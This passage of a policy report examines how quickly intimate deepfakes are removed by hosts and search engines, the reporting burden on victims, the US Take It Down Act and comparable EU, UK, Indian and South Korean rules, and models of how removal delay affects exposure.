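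Sites that specialise in deepfakes vary just as much. In their study of deepfake forums, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe one that doesn't honour takedown requests or provide a way to make them, and another that generally seems to comply. On the message board 4chan, posts disappear by themselves within days, so a notice would probably arrive too late to matter.

A better test of small hosts would send notices directly to a random sample and record what each host did. The 4% shows how long the images stay up, but without such a test we can't tell how much of the delay comes from hosts that refuse to remove them and how much from hosts that never heard from the victim.

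### Removal from search results

Google acted on these notices much sooner than the hosts did. In the first version of the study, the results section, which accompanies the plotted data, gives a median of 11.37 days for Google to de-index an address, with 10.32% de-indexed within 48 hours. By day 61, Google had de-indexed nearly all of the addresses. The abstract instead gives a median of 11.7 days, and the introduction gives 11.7% de-indexed within 48 hours.

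Google removed non-commercial images from its search results faster than commercial ones. In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that Google de-indexed more than half of the non-commercial URLs within 48 hours. This is the most encouraging result in either study for victims who mainly fear that someone will search for their name.

Google may also keep listing a page long after it has gone offline. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched in late September 2026 for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for deepfake pornography, celebrity leaks or voyeuristic pictures. They found results for 50 members, 46 of them women. Manipulated sexual images of eight women were online at the time. For 26 members, the search returned pages from domains that the authorities had already seized, and one of those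 domains had been offline for nearly four months.

Shultz and colleagues did not report any of these pages, so their audit can't show how Google would have responded to a complaint. It does suggest that seizing a site doesn't reliably remove its pages from search results. A dead link doesn't show the image, but it still puts a politician's name next to a pornography site's. The researchers want search engines to drop every page on a domain once authorities seize it, which would spare victims from requesting the removal of each page separately.

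### What victim services achieve

Specialist services report much higher removal rates. The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, which contacts websites on behalf of adults, has reported a rate of over 90%. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can order a host to remove an image, has reported success in about 90% of cases. South Korea's state support centre for victims of digital sex crimes reports how many times it helped with deletion instead of a success rate. In 2024 it helped about 300,000 times, for roughly 10,000 people, or about 30 times per person.

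Like the takedown companies that work for banks, these services have experience dealing with hosts. But a high removal rate covers only the images a service has found and reported. The rates also combine deepfakes with other intimate images, so they don't show whether deepfakes are harder to remove. Nor do they show how long removal took.

People who go to a helpline may also differ from those who don't. Some will have clearer evidence or images on better-known sites, while others will come because they have already tried and failed to get the images removed themselves. It would therefore be wrong to credit expert help with the whole gap between 4% and 90%, especially since many of the hosts counted in the 4% figure may never have received a notice.

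### The work of reporting

Some victims in the survey by Umbach and colleagues told nobody, and earlier studies commonly found the same reluctance to report. The reporting forms may be part of the reason.

Li and colleagues found that each of X's reporting procedures asked for something a victim might not want to give. The copyright form required a full name, a street address, a legal declaration and a link to the original picture, which is a problem if the original was a private photo the victim never put online. The nudity form asked for official identification but not an address. In a trial run, X responded to a short copyright notice by asking for more information before it would act.

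X also sent the uploader a complete copy of each copyright report. The audit used fictitious names and addresses, but a real victim who used the same form could be sending her home address to her abuser. A former partner may already know it, but a stranger like the man who targeted Joanne Chew might learn it from the report.

Even a successful report may remove only one copy. Before the main test, Li and colleagues posted duplicates of a picture and reported one of them. The others stayed up, whether they came from the same account or a different one. A victim could list several web addresses on one form, but she had to find them all first, which for someone like Chew means a great deal of searching through pornography of herself.

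Victims can also find it hard to describe the abuse. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) recounts an experiment in which volunteers posed as victims and tried to report non-consensual pornography. They ran into obstacles and struggled to write anything in the empty text box, even though the abuse was imaginary. A real victim has to write the description while distressed, and perhaps rewrite it for several websites that each ask for different details.

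Qiwei and colleagues, from the same Michigan group, conclude from interviews with people who have been through the process that reporting is hostile as well as ineffective. In interviews by Equality Now and the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, every survivor who had formally reported abuse described the experience as overwhelmingly negative. These groups were small and self-selected, so they can't show how often reports go badly, but their complaints match the audit's finding that a woman could complete the correct form for her situation on X and hear nothing for three weeks.

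If platforms responded faster, survivors would wait less but would still have to do most of these tasks. Li told Hindi that survivors have to repeat them all when the images appear on a new website.

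## What do the new removal laws demand, and what has enforcement shown?

Since 19 May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove an intimate deepfake within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, regardless of who owns the copyright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the rule, has written to large platforms and warned a dozen smaller websites. As of early December, it does not appear to have brought a case against any platform for ignoring a request. Neither the FTC nor the platforms seem to have published figures on how often deepfakes are removed on time.

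### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. Section 3 of the act sets out what platforms must do.

Section 3 applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for what their users post. It also applies to any service that publishes non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business, so a deepfake site is covered even if it chooses all its videos itself. The Act excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly publish material they choose themselves and offer comments or chat only as a secondary feature.

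The Take It Down Act doesn't mention search engines, and a search engine isn't obviously a forum for users' posts. Google accepts requests to remove fake sexual images from its results, but it may not have to do so within 48 hours. This gap matters because de-indexing was the quickest remedy in Li and colleagues' study of copyright notices.

The Act's criminal part covers "digital forgeries", which it defines as intimate images, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Section 3, which covers removal, refers only to "intimate visual depictions", but the FTC tells businesses in its compliance guide that these include digital forgeries. It is less clear whether a platform must also remove an obvious fake, such as a crude collage with a real woman's face.

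A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and contact details. The procedure resembles the DMCA's, but the differences mostly favour the person complaining.

| | DMCA | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Copyright owner or agent | Person shown, or someone authorised to act for them |
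| Sworn statement | Yes, of authority to act for the owner | No |
| Time limit | "Expeditiously" | As soon as possible, and within 48 hours |
| Other copies on the service | Only those the notice identifies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Uploader's right of reply | Counter-notice | None in the Act |
| Risk to a host that ignores a request | Loss of safe harbour | FTC action and civil penalties |

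The Act does not require a home address or official identification, both of which X required from one group or the other in the 2024 audit. An email address would presumably be enough. But section 3 does not stop a platform from forwarding the request to the uploader, as X did with copyright reports, so a victim who uses her real name, as the signature implies, still has to trust the platform with it.

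She must also include any information that would help the platform decide whether she consented. This can be hard to supply, because a woman who never agreed to a fake has no record of refusing. The Act protects the platform from liability if it removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Section 230 already gave platforms much of that protection, so the larger change is that leaving the image up can now be expensive. Critics object that this combination encourages platforms to delete lawful material too.

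### When the clock starts

The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request. If someone posts a fake on 1 March and the woman in it finds and reports it on 1 August, a platform that deletes it on 3 August has complied, although the fake was online for five months. For someone like Joanne Chew, the law shortens only the time between report and removal.

The word "valid" also leaves some room for delay. The Act doesn't specify how a platform must handle a request that lacks one of the four elements. A platform could ask for more information, as X did in the Michigan researchers' trial run, and argue that the time limit for removal had not started. The FTC advises platforms to give every request a number and to tell people whether they removed the content "or if not, why". With that record, a victim could at least show when she complained and what the platform replied.

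### Other copies

Besides removing the reported image, a platform must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". That wording limits the duty. "Known" suggests copies the platform can already recognise, and "identical" might not include a cropped version or one with a new caption. The law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is also unclear.

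The FTC interprets the duty to remove duplicates more strictly than the law's wording requires. In its guide, it tells platforms that they "must find and remove" duplicates within the same 48 hours, and that victims do not have to report each one. If platforms follow this advice, it will fix one of the faults found in the 2024 audit, where X removed a reported picture but left up its duplicates. However, a court might not accept the FTC's interpretation. The duty also applies only to the platform that received the request, so removing a copy from another service requires a separate request to that service.

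The Act also does not clearly require a platform to stop the same file from being uploaded again later. The FTC only asks businesses to "consider" hashing for that purpose. It also suggests that they share the hashes of removed images with a service run by NCMEC, the US child protection centre, for images of minors, and with StopNCII.org for images of adults. Both services pass the hashes to other platforms. Section 3 is therefore somewhat stronger than ordinary notice-and-takedown but weaker than notice-and-staydown.

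### What a violation could cost

A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" breaks an FTC rule and risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Only the FTC enforces section 3, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignored them. The FTC can act against non-profit organisations as well as companies.

The law firm Reed Smith, in *covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, considers violations easy to detect. The FTC can check whether a website explains how to request removal, and then needs only one complaint showing that someone submitted a valid request and the image stayed up. This may be too confident about single failures, since a platform that removed 10,000 images on time and missed one could argue that it had reasonably complied.

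The penalty is large for a single image but small relative to a big platform's revenue. If the new law had applied to the 25 nudity reports that X ignored in the 2024 audit, and each had counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would have been about $1.3 million. If the FTC pursued only one ignored request in a thousand, the expected penalty for each would be about $53, which is probably less than it costs to have a lawyer review a difficult one. The main risk for a large company is an investigation that finds thousands of violations at once.

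### The first six months

On 11 May 2026, according to Orrick, the FTC began by writing to at least 15 leading companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, TikTok and X. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, signed by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, mostly repeats the advice in the business guide and contains no accusations. On 19 May the FTC opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that has ignored a valid request or offers no way to make one.

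A day later the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, which turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. It objected that the companies gave victims no way to request removal of images that appeared on their sites. The FTC asked each company to contact it within 48 hours to discuss the company's plans, but added that the letter was not a formal finding that the company had broken the law. The FTC did not name the companies publicly, so outsiders can't check whether any complied.

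These nudify sites were odd first targets for a removal law. A nudify site does most of its harm by making the image and giving it to a customer, who can then post it anywhere. The site could add a working removal form, answer every request within a day and still go on producing fakes. But outsiders could easily see that the form was missing, and Reed Smith expected the FTC to find that kind of violation first. Checking whether a large platform deletes what people report takes complaints, records and time.

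The FTC (2026) said in May that it was already investigating violations. In September it was still asking victims to come forward (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it scheduled an event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), for December. In October the FTC (2026) took to court a firm that sold help to victims of sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images, alleging that the firm misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. The court temporarily halted the firm's activities. The case concerned deceptive marketing and did not test the 48-hour rule.

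Prosecutors have used the Act's criminal part sooner, partly because it applied as soon as the president signed the Act in May 2025, while Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for section 3. Around the time section 3 took effect, the legal blog Inside Privacy reported that the Justice Department had won one conviction and announced two arrests. In June the department also seized the deepfake sites CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, according to Daily Security Review's *DOJ Seizes CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com in First TAKE IT DOWN Act Case*.

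The absence of a case against a platform is hard to interpret. Large platforms may be complying. The FTC may also be building cases it hasn't announced, since investigations of big companies often take more than a year. A third possibility is that enforcement is politically uneven. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator in advance that she expected this, with little consequence for platforms close to the administration, X in particular. Six months without a case is too short a time to show whether she was right. The number of complaints against each platform would help distinguish these explanations, but the Act doesn't require the FTC to publish it. The Act also doesn't require platforms to report how many requests they receive or how quickly they act.

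### A review of 16 reporting forms

The best independent check so far is Indicator's review of 16 apps and platforms, repeated three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, Indicator had found some way to report an intimate deepfake on every service except Apple's App Store. The store let logged-in users report an app for pornography but had no option for intimate deepfakes, and Apple did not reply to Indicator's questions. An app store may not count as a forum for users' posts, so the missing option is not necessarily a violation.

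The existing forms varied a good deal. X had added an option that names the Take It Down Act. On Bluesky, a victim had to choose "Adult content" before reaching the option for deepfakes, and apparently needed an account to report anything. According to the FTC's guide for platforms, the Act also protects people without accounts. Snapchat's in-app menu had no specific option for fakes, and Tumblr's form for the new law didn't mention them. Someone whose photo a classmate has put through a nudify app may not realise that "intimate images shared without consent" includes AI-generated images.

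Even a good removal form doesn't help people who can't find it. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, who found that advertisements for paid services can push the platforms' own forms down the search results. Some of those services don't specialise in such images. The FTC's October case suggests the risk to frightened people who click on the wrong advertisement.

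A review of forms can't show whether anyone reads the reports, how many images come down, or how soon. X already had a form for non-consensual nudity at the time of the 2024 audit, and it made no difference. Meta told Indicator that it had been complying for several months, but gave no removal times that an outsider could check.

Repeating the 2024 audit would settle more questions, but the same design may no longer work. The Act protects an "identifiable individual", and the women in the audit's pictures did not exist. A platform that left up such a picture would arguably not have broken the law, even if its reviewer did not know the woman was invented. Researchers would need adult volunteers who consented to the use of their faces, which raises the ethical problem that the invented women were meant to avoid.

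### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal content and sets no fixed deadline in hours for acting on a notice. Article 16 requires all hosts to accept electronic notices that explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address. The host must then decide in a timely, diligent and objective manner. Anyone may send a notice, while the American deadline applies only to requests from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them.

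National regulators can appoint "trusted flaggers", organisations that must have expertise in a type of illegal content and be independent of the platforms. Online platforms must give priority to notices from these flaggers and decide on them without undue delay. The history of phishing suggests that experienced senders get better results, and this rule writes that advantage into law. A victim still has to find a flagger that handles intimate images in her country, and priority doesn't guarantee removal.

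The EU also requires all but the smallest hosts to publish yearly reports with the number of notices they received and the median time they took to act. As with phishing sites, a median can hide the minority of items that stay up for a long time. Hosts must tell uploaders why their content was removed, and uploaders can challenge the decision. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be billions of euros for the largest platforms.

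Using these powers, the European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content, because their reporting forms had unnecessary steps and confusing designs. The finding is an accusation that Meta can contest, but it went further than anything the FTC has announced against a large platform under section 3.

The Digital Services Act relies on other EU and national laws to define which images are illegal. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

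The EU's Court of Justice has opened another route, through data protection law. Its *Russmedia* judgment of 2 December 2025 concerned an anonymous advertisement posted on a Romanian classifieds site in 2018. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed the advertisement less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, and it stayed available there.

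Russmedia did almost everything right by the standards of notice-and-takedown, but the court held that the operator of an online marketplace shares responsibility under data protection law for the personal data in its advertisements. The operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, before publishing them. It must also check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent, and take security measures against such advertisements being copied to other sites. It can't use the liability exemption for hosts to avoid these duties.

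This rule is much more demanding than removal on request, because the site must check material before anyone can see it. There is a good case for it on these facts, since one hour was long enough for the copies to spread. It is uncertain how far the rule extends, because a classifieds site publishes relatively few items and has a commercial role in them. If the same reasoning applied to social networks, they would have to check consent for an enormous number of posts, and it is hard to see how they could do that without identifying most of their users.

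### Britain, India and South Korea

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 originally set no deadline in hours either. It requires services to have systems that take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In February 2026 the government announced that it would amend its Crime and Policing Bill to add a 48-hour limit for intimate images. Under the plan, a victim would report an image once, and several platforms would remove it and block later uploads. That would address the repeated reporting that survivors describe, and it goes well beyond what American law requires. The plan depends on a working system for sharing hashes between companies, which a deadline alone doesn't create.

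India has the shortest time limit. Its rules for online intermediaries used to give platforms 24 hours to take down content after a complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including artificially altered images. Amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut this to two hours. Platforms now have three hours to obey a removal order from a court or the government, down from 36. A platform that fails to comply can lose its safe harbour.

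India's two-hour limit would spare victims a good deal of exposure if hosts met it. But a moderator who receives a complaint in one of India's many languages has little time to find out whether the person consented, so hosts often have to delete automatically or miss the deadline. The Indian rule also covers impersonation that isn't sexual, whereas section 3 of the American Act does not apply to a fake of someone fully clothed. The proposed American NO FAKES Act would extend removal to voices and likenesses more generally.

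South Korea requires both removal and filtering. Its Telecommunications Business Act requires online services to delete illegal sexual recordings and deepfakes without delay after a report. Since December 2021, larger services have also had to compare new uploads with a database of material the authorities have already identified. Parliament passed these rules after the Nth Room case, in which abusers coerced women and girls into making sexual images and sold access to the images in Telegram chat rooms. The filtering covers only public posts, so it would not have applied to the private chat rooms that prompted the law.

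### What the removal duties don't cover

In all these countries, the duty to remove usually begins with a report. Many victims never make one, and a faster deadline helps them only if it persuades more of them to report, which it might if they hear that reports now work. In the United States, a stranger who finds a fake can't trigger the 48-hour deadline without the victim's authorization, which is a particular obstacle when the victim doesn't know the fake exists.

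The American duty to remove copies doesn't cover new variants, since a new fake of a woman isn't identical to anything she has already reported. Even the Korean database, which checks files at upload, contains only material that someone has already identified.

The Act covers some private messages, but it is hard to use against fakes shared in them. Its definition of a covered platform lists messages among the kinds of user content, and the FTC's guide gives messaging services as an example. But a victim has to give enough information to locate the image, and, as Indicator points out, many fakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages that victims can't see. A schoolgirl who hears from a friend that classmates are sharing a fake of her may be able to tell the platform only which app they are using.

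Some hosts will not cooperate whatever the deadline. One of the deepfake forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied offers no way to request removal, which looks like a clear violation of section 3 if the forum serves the American public. The FTC could collect a penalty only if it found out who runs the forum and the owner had money or property within reach of an American court.

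## How fast must removal be to prevent harm?

Removing a post after 48 hours can prevent most of its views or almost none, depending on how quickly people lose interest in it. The simplest way to estimate the effect is to suppose that the views still to come halve every h hours. If a host removes the post T hours after it went up, the removal prevents this share of all its views:

2^(−T/h)

If h is 24 hours, half of a post's views are still to come after one day and a quarter after two, so removing it at 48 hours prevents 25% of its views. But the 48-hour limit in the Take It Down Act starts only when the victim reports the post, so the last column of the table adds a day for her to find it.

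| Time in which remaining views halve | Views prevented, removal 48 hours after posting | Views prevented, removal 72 hours after posting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 days | 87% | 81% |

The extra day halves the benefit for the post in the middle row but makes little difference for the slow post. Even the shorter delay is far too long for the fast post.

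### How quickly posts lose their audience

Most Twitter posts are closer to the top row than to the others. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly checked the view counts of several thousand tweets in January 2023. They report in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* that the median tweet got half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite longer half-lives for other platforms, with 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. Their figure for Twitter is 24 minutes, but the difference between 24 and 80 minutes hardly matters when the deadline is two days.

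However, the formula is too pessimistic about late removal, because many posts keep a small audience for longer than it predicts. With a half-life of 80 minutes, the formula implies that only about one view in 260,000 comes after the first day. Yet about a third of the tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues followed gained more than 10% in views between the first day and the third. The formula fits the evidence from Facebook better. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) found that views there declined roughly exponentially over several days, though its example of a widely shared post had new bursts of views days after it appeared.

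### How long illegal posts stay up

The other half of the calculation is T, the time a post stays online. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove or restrict content to report the date it was posted and the date they acted to a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected the 2024 records in which five platforms gave illegality as their reason.

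A survival curve, e^(−t/τ), fitted to each platform's removal delays gives the share of items still online t days after posting, where τ is the platform's mean delay. TikTok's mean was about 6 days, so its curve implies that e^(−2/6), or 72%, of the items were still up after two days.

| Platform | Records | Mean delay from posting (τ) | Still online after 48 hours, from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
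| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 72% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 94% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 98% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 99% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 99% |

Truong and colleagues call these means optimistic, because more items stayed up for very long periods than the curve allows for.

The averages also combine very different material. Copyright violations account for 92% of the YouTube records, so the 286-day average is weak evidence of how long deepfakes stay up. YouTube's privacy cases took a mean of 2,362 days, or about six and a half years. TikTok is the only platform with a separate figure for non-consensual intimate images. It removed 12,271 of them after a mean of 6 days, compared with one day for content that endangered children and 54 days for fraud.

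To estimate how such delays affect a post's spread, the researchers simulated about 10,000 accounts, connected in a pattern taken from real Twitter followers. At each step, an account can post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing. An illegal post has the same chance of removal at every step, set to match a given mean delay, and removal deletes it from every feed at once. The researchers compared the results with runs without removals.

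When the mean delay before removal was under nine hours, removal reduced three measures of the spread of illegal posts by about 95% to 100%: their share of users' feeds, the number of times people saw them and the number of people who saw any. With a mean delay of one day, the last two fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made practically no difference to how much illegal material was in circulation. The mean delays on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube were all longer than that.

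Real platforms may need to act even faster than the simulation suggests. Several of the same researchers later calibrated an extended version of the simulator against Italian tweets about vaccines (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026, *If It Looks Like a User*). A post's first reshare typically came after 4.9 hours in that version, compared with about six minutes in the real data. The researchers attribute the gap to how the simulator schedules users' actions. If the earlier version has the same fault, real posts reach many more people in their first nine hours than the simulated ones did.

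The half-life arithmetic also suggests that 60% is too high for a platform like Twitter. When removal times follow Truong's curve, some posts come down within minutes and others last for days, and the average share of views prevented is

1 ÷ (1 + 0.69 × τ/h)

When removal takes 24 hours on average, it prevents 60% of views only if a post's views have a half-life of about 25 hours. With a half-life of 80 minutes, it prevents 7%. The true figure for Twitter is probably somewhat higher, since this calculation ignores the long tail of later views.

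### Most of the delay comes before the report

Platforms say they act quickly once they are notified about a post. According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between notice and action in 2024. In earlier reports under German and Austrian law, platforms said they had removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours. If those figures are right, most of the weeks or months of delay recorded in the database passed before anyone reported the post or the platform detected it.

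A legal deadline for acting on notices can shorten only the delay after a platform is notified. If Facebook took a full day to act on each notice, acting instantly would cut its mean delay from posting to removal from 31 days to 30. A deadline would save more time in the slowest cases, but the database doesn't record when the platform received a notice, so it can't show how much. Truong and colleagues want the EU to require that date, which would show how much of the delay is the platform's fault.

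The database has other weaknesses, mainly that platforms fill it in themselves. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined the 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X claimed to have acted on every item the day it appeared, without any automation, which contradicts X's own transparency report. Truong and colleagues left X out for this reason. On other platforms, the creation date may be when a user opened an account instead of when they posted, which would make some delays look much too long.

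Truong's sample may also be unrepresentative, because most platforms labelled fewer than 1% of their removals "illegal" and described the rest as breaches of their own rules. If a moderator deletes a fake nude under a platform's nudity policy, the case may never enter the sample. The cases labelled illegal may be unusually slow ones that needed legal review. TikTok, for example, reported acting on 89% of all items the day they appeared, but its mean time for illegal content was six days. The records also leave out items that never came down, which makes removal look faster than it was.

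Independent checks of platforms' removal figures are rare. *PoliTok-DE* (2025) collected German political videos from TikTok and later tried to retrieve them. It estimated that the platform had deleted 13% of the videos from a federal election, far more than TikTok's published figures suggest. This casts doubt on TikTok's count of removals, though not directly on its reported removal times.

### What removal after a day prevents

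Schneider and Rizoiu are more hopeful about slow removal, even on Twitter. They model harmful posts much as epidemiologists model an infection, by counting how many more harmful posts each one triggers. One of their examples is #climatescam, a hashtag associated with climate change denial. At the typical values in their data, a post leads directly to 0.75 others. Each of those leads to another 0.75, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including the first.

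Suppose the platform deletes each of these posts 24 hours after it appears. Half of the direct responses to a post come within 7.5 minutes, but about 14% would have come after the first day. Deletion prevents those, so each post leads to 0.648 others instead of 0.75. The total falls from 4 posts to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.648) = 2.84, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, a hashtag about nationalist politics on which posts set off fewer others, the reduction is 13%. Rizoiu and Schneider, writing for general readers, put the best case at 50%.

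How much harm a late removal can prevent depends heavily on how responses to a post decline over time. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that responses follow a power law, which declines steeply at first and then much more slowly than an exponential. If responses declined exponentially with the same half-life of 7.5 minutes, removing the post after 24 hours would prevent almost no harm.

Schneider and Rizoiu's 29% reduction also requires the platform to find and delete every follow-on post within a day. If it deleted only the original post, the total would be 1 + (0.648 × 4), or about 3.6 posts, and the reduction would shrink to 10%. A victim who has to report each copy separately would probably see a reduction closer to 10%. Schneider and Rizoiu treat 24 hours as the EU's limit, but the Digital Services Act sets no number of hours. They also measure the delay from posting, so the model leaves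 out the time before anyone sends a notice.

Two studies of Facebook examined posts that had actually disappeared. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, followed 2,551 American news pages around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook did not disclose how many people saw each post, so they counted engagement (reactions, shares and comments). To predict how much engagement a deleted post would have gained, they used the average growth of surviving posts from the same page.

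Before the attack, the deleted posts had stayed up for a median of 21 hours, and deletion prevented an estimated 21% of their engagement, because 90% of all engagement on these pages came within 30 hours of posting. On 12 January, Facebook began deleting older posts. Of the posts it deleted over the next few days, those that had been up for more than 30 hours lost only 0.6% of their predicted engagement.

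A few popular posts received much of the engagement that Facebook's deletions came too late to prevent. Of the 3,843 posts deleted before the attack, 61 had gone viral, and these had received 45% of the engagement. They also stayed up about three hours longer than the typical deleted post. In the hour before the typical deletion, a viral post gained 1,583 engagements and an ordinary one 7.5, so Facebook could have prevented far more engagement by reviewing popular posts first. Twitter doesn't seem to have put popular posts first either, since *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that hateful tweets with more engagement were no more likely to be removed.

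The second study, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), covered 2.6 million posts from news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian in the summer of 2023. It estimates that deletion prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), a post typically drew half its engagement within three hours and 83.5% within 48 hours. Deletion at 48 hours would therefore have prevented about a sixth of a typical post's engagement, whereas the half-life formula, with h set to three hours, predicts 0.002%.

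| Study | What it counts | When removal happens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Views in a simulation | One day after posting on average | About 60% |
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Follow-on posts in a model | Exactly 24 hours after each post | 13% and 29% |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Engagement on Facebook | Median of 21 hours after posting | 21% |
| Edelson and colleagues | Engagement on Facebook | When real posts disappeared | 24% to 30% |

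The Facebook results deserve the most weight because they come from real posts and real deletion times. But the researchers still had to predict how much engagement the deleted posts would have gained, and they could not see who had deleted them. Goldstein and colleagues argue from patterns in the data that Facebook deleted most of them. That may be right for news pages, but in the German TikTok collection, creators had withdrawn about two thirds of the missing videos. If users also withdrew many of the Facebook posts voluntarily, the studies would be weaker evidence of how fast the company's moderators work, though the figures for how quickly engagement accumulates would still hold.

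None of these studies measured intimate deepfakes. Most of the posts that disappeared in the second Facebook study were spam, and people may share a fake nude faster or more privately than spam. Still, removing a post about a day after it appears seems likely to prevent a minority of its exposure on a fast platform, perhaps a fifth to a third. Later removal will usually prevent less.

### The Taylor Swift images

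In January 2024, an X post with fake nudes of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it, according to a Verge report quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. Other news reports give different view counts. *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024), an AFP story in the Jamaica Observer, gives 47 million for one image, while NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives 27 million in 19 hours.

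Seventeen hours is fast by the standards of every study above. The 48-hour rule did not exist yet, but the removal would have met it even if the time were counted from when the post went up. According to The Verge's figures, the post gained an average of 2.6 million views an hour, so X could have prevented tens of millions of views by removing it within the first few hours. Nobody knows how many later views the removal prevented.

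Few victims could get even that response. Some of Swift's fans said that their mass reporting had brought the images down, and an ordinary person doesn't have that many people to report a post. Removing the post didn't clear the images from X, because other accounts were already reposting them. According to NBC Washington, a watermark on the images pointed to a years-old website known for fake nudes.

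One response to cases like this is to demand faster decisions, but a limit as short as India's two hours can leave little time for checking. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour limit, partly because platforms would have had to decide without waiting for a judge. Goldstein and colleagues suggest looking at ways to slow the spread of posts instead. Truong and colleagues propose that platforms show a doubtful post to fewer people while reviewing it.

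Slowing a post's spread could help by leaving more views to prevent when it is removed. Under the formula at the start of this section, if a platform stretched the half-life from 6 hours to 12 without changing the eventual audience, removal at 24 hours would prevent 25% of views instead of 6%, and removal at 48 hours would prevent 6% instead of 0.4%. But the platform would need an early alert, such as a burst of reports or an unusual rise in views. A post spreading quickly among a few hundred pupils at one school might not stand out.

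### When people search for the victim's name

Most intimate deepfakes never reach as large an audience as the Swift images did. For someone like Joanne Chew, much of the harm comes later and more slowly, when an employer, a client or a new partner searches for her name. Views from searches don't fade the way views from a social media feed do, because they depend on interest in the person rather than on how new the post is. They may increase when she applies for a job.

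Suppose a fake of a woman gets 10,000 views in its first week. After that, ten people a month find it by searching for her name, which adds 600 views over five years. If the host removes the fake after six months, the removal prevents 540 of the 10,600 views, or only about 5%. But those 540 are 90% of the views by people who were looking for her, which may be the most harmful. Taking another two weeks to remove it would add only about five views.

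No published study appears to have measured how many people find deepfakes this way. The best indirect evidence is that some kinds of content keep drawing viewers for months. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) followed YouTube videos on controversial topics for 120 days and found that few had stopped gaining views by the end, whereas tweets about them died out much sooner. Schneider and Rizoiu cite half-lives that range even more widely, up to nearly four months for Pinterest. Videos on pornography sites, where Chew found most of the fakes of her, probably behave more like YouTube videos than tweets, because visitors find them through searches and listings.

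Truong and colleagues therefore go too far in calling removal "futile" after 46 days. Their simulation covers posts that spread from feed to feed and doesn't include a search engine. In the study of copyright notices, Google took a median of about 11 days to de-index a page. That can be fast enough for a victim who fears that a background check will turn up the page, though it would have been too slow to help with the post on X.

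Late removal has to be fairly thorough to achieve this. If ten pages show the fake and Google drops only the first, a search for the victim's name may bring up the second. Early spread also makes later removal harder, because any viewer can save the file and post it elsewhere, as other users did with Ron's videos of Chew. Removing those copies from her search results was still worth doing months later, because it could keep future employers from finding them.

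## Can automated matching keep removed files down and catch new fakes?

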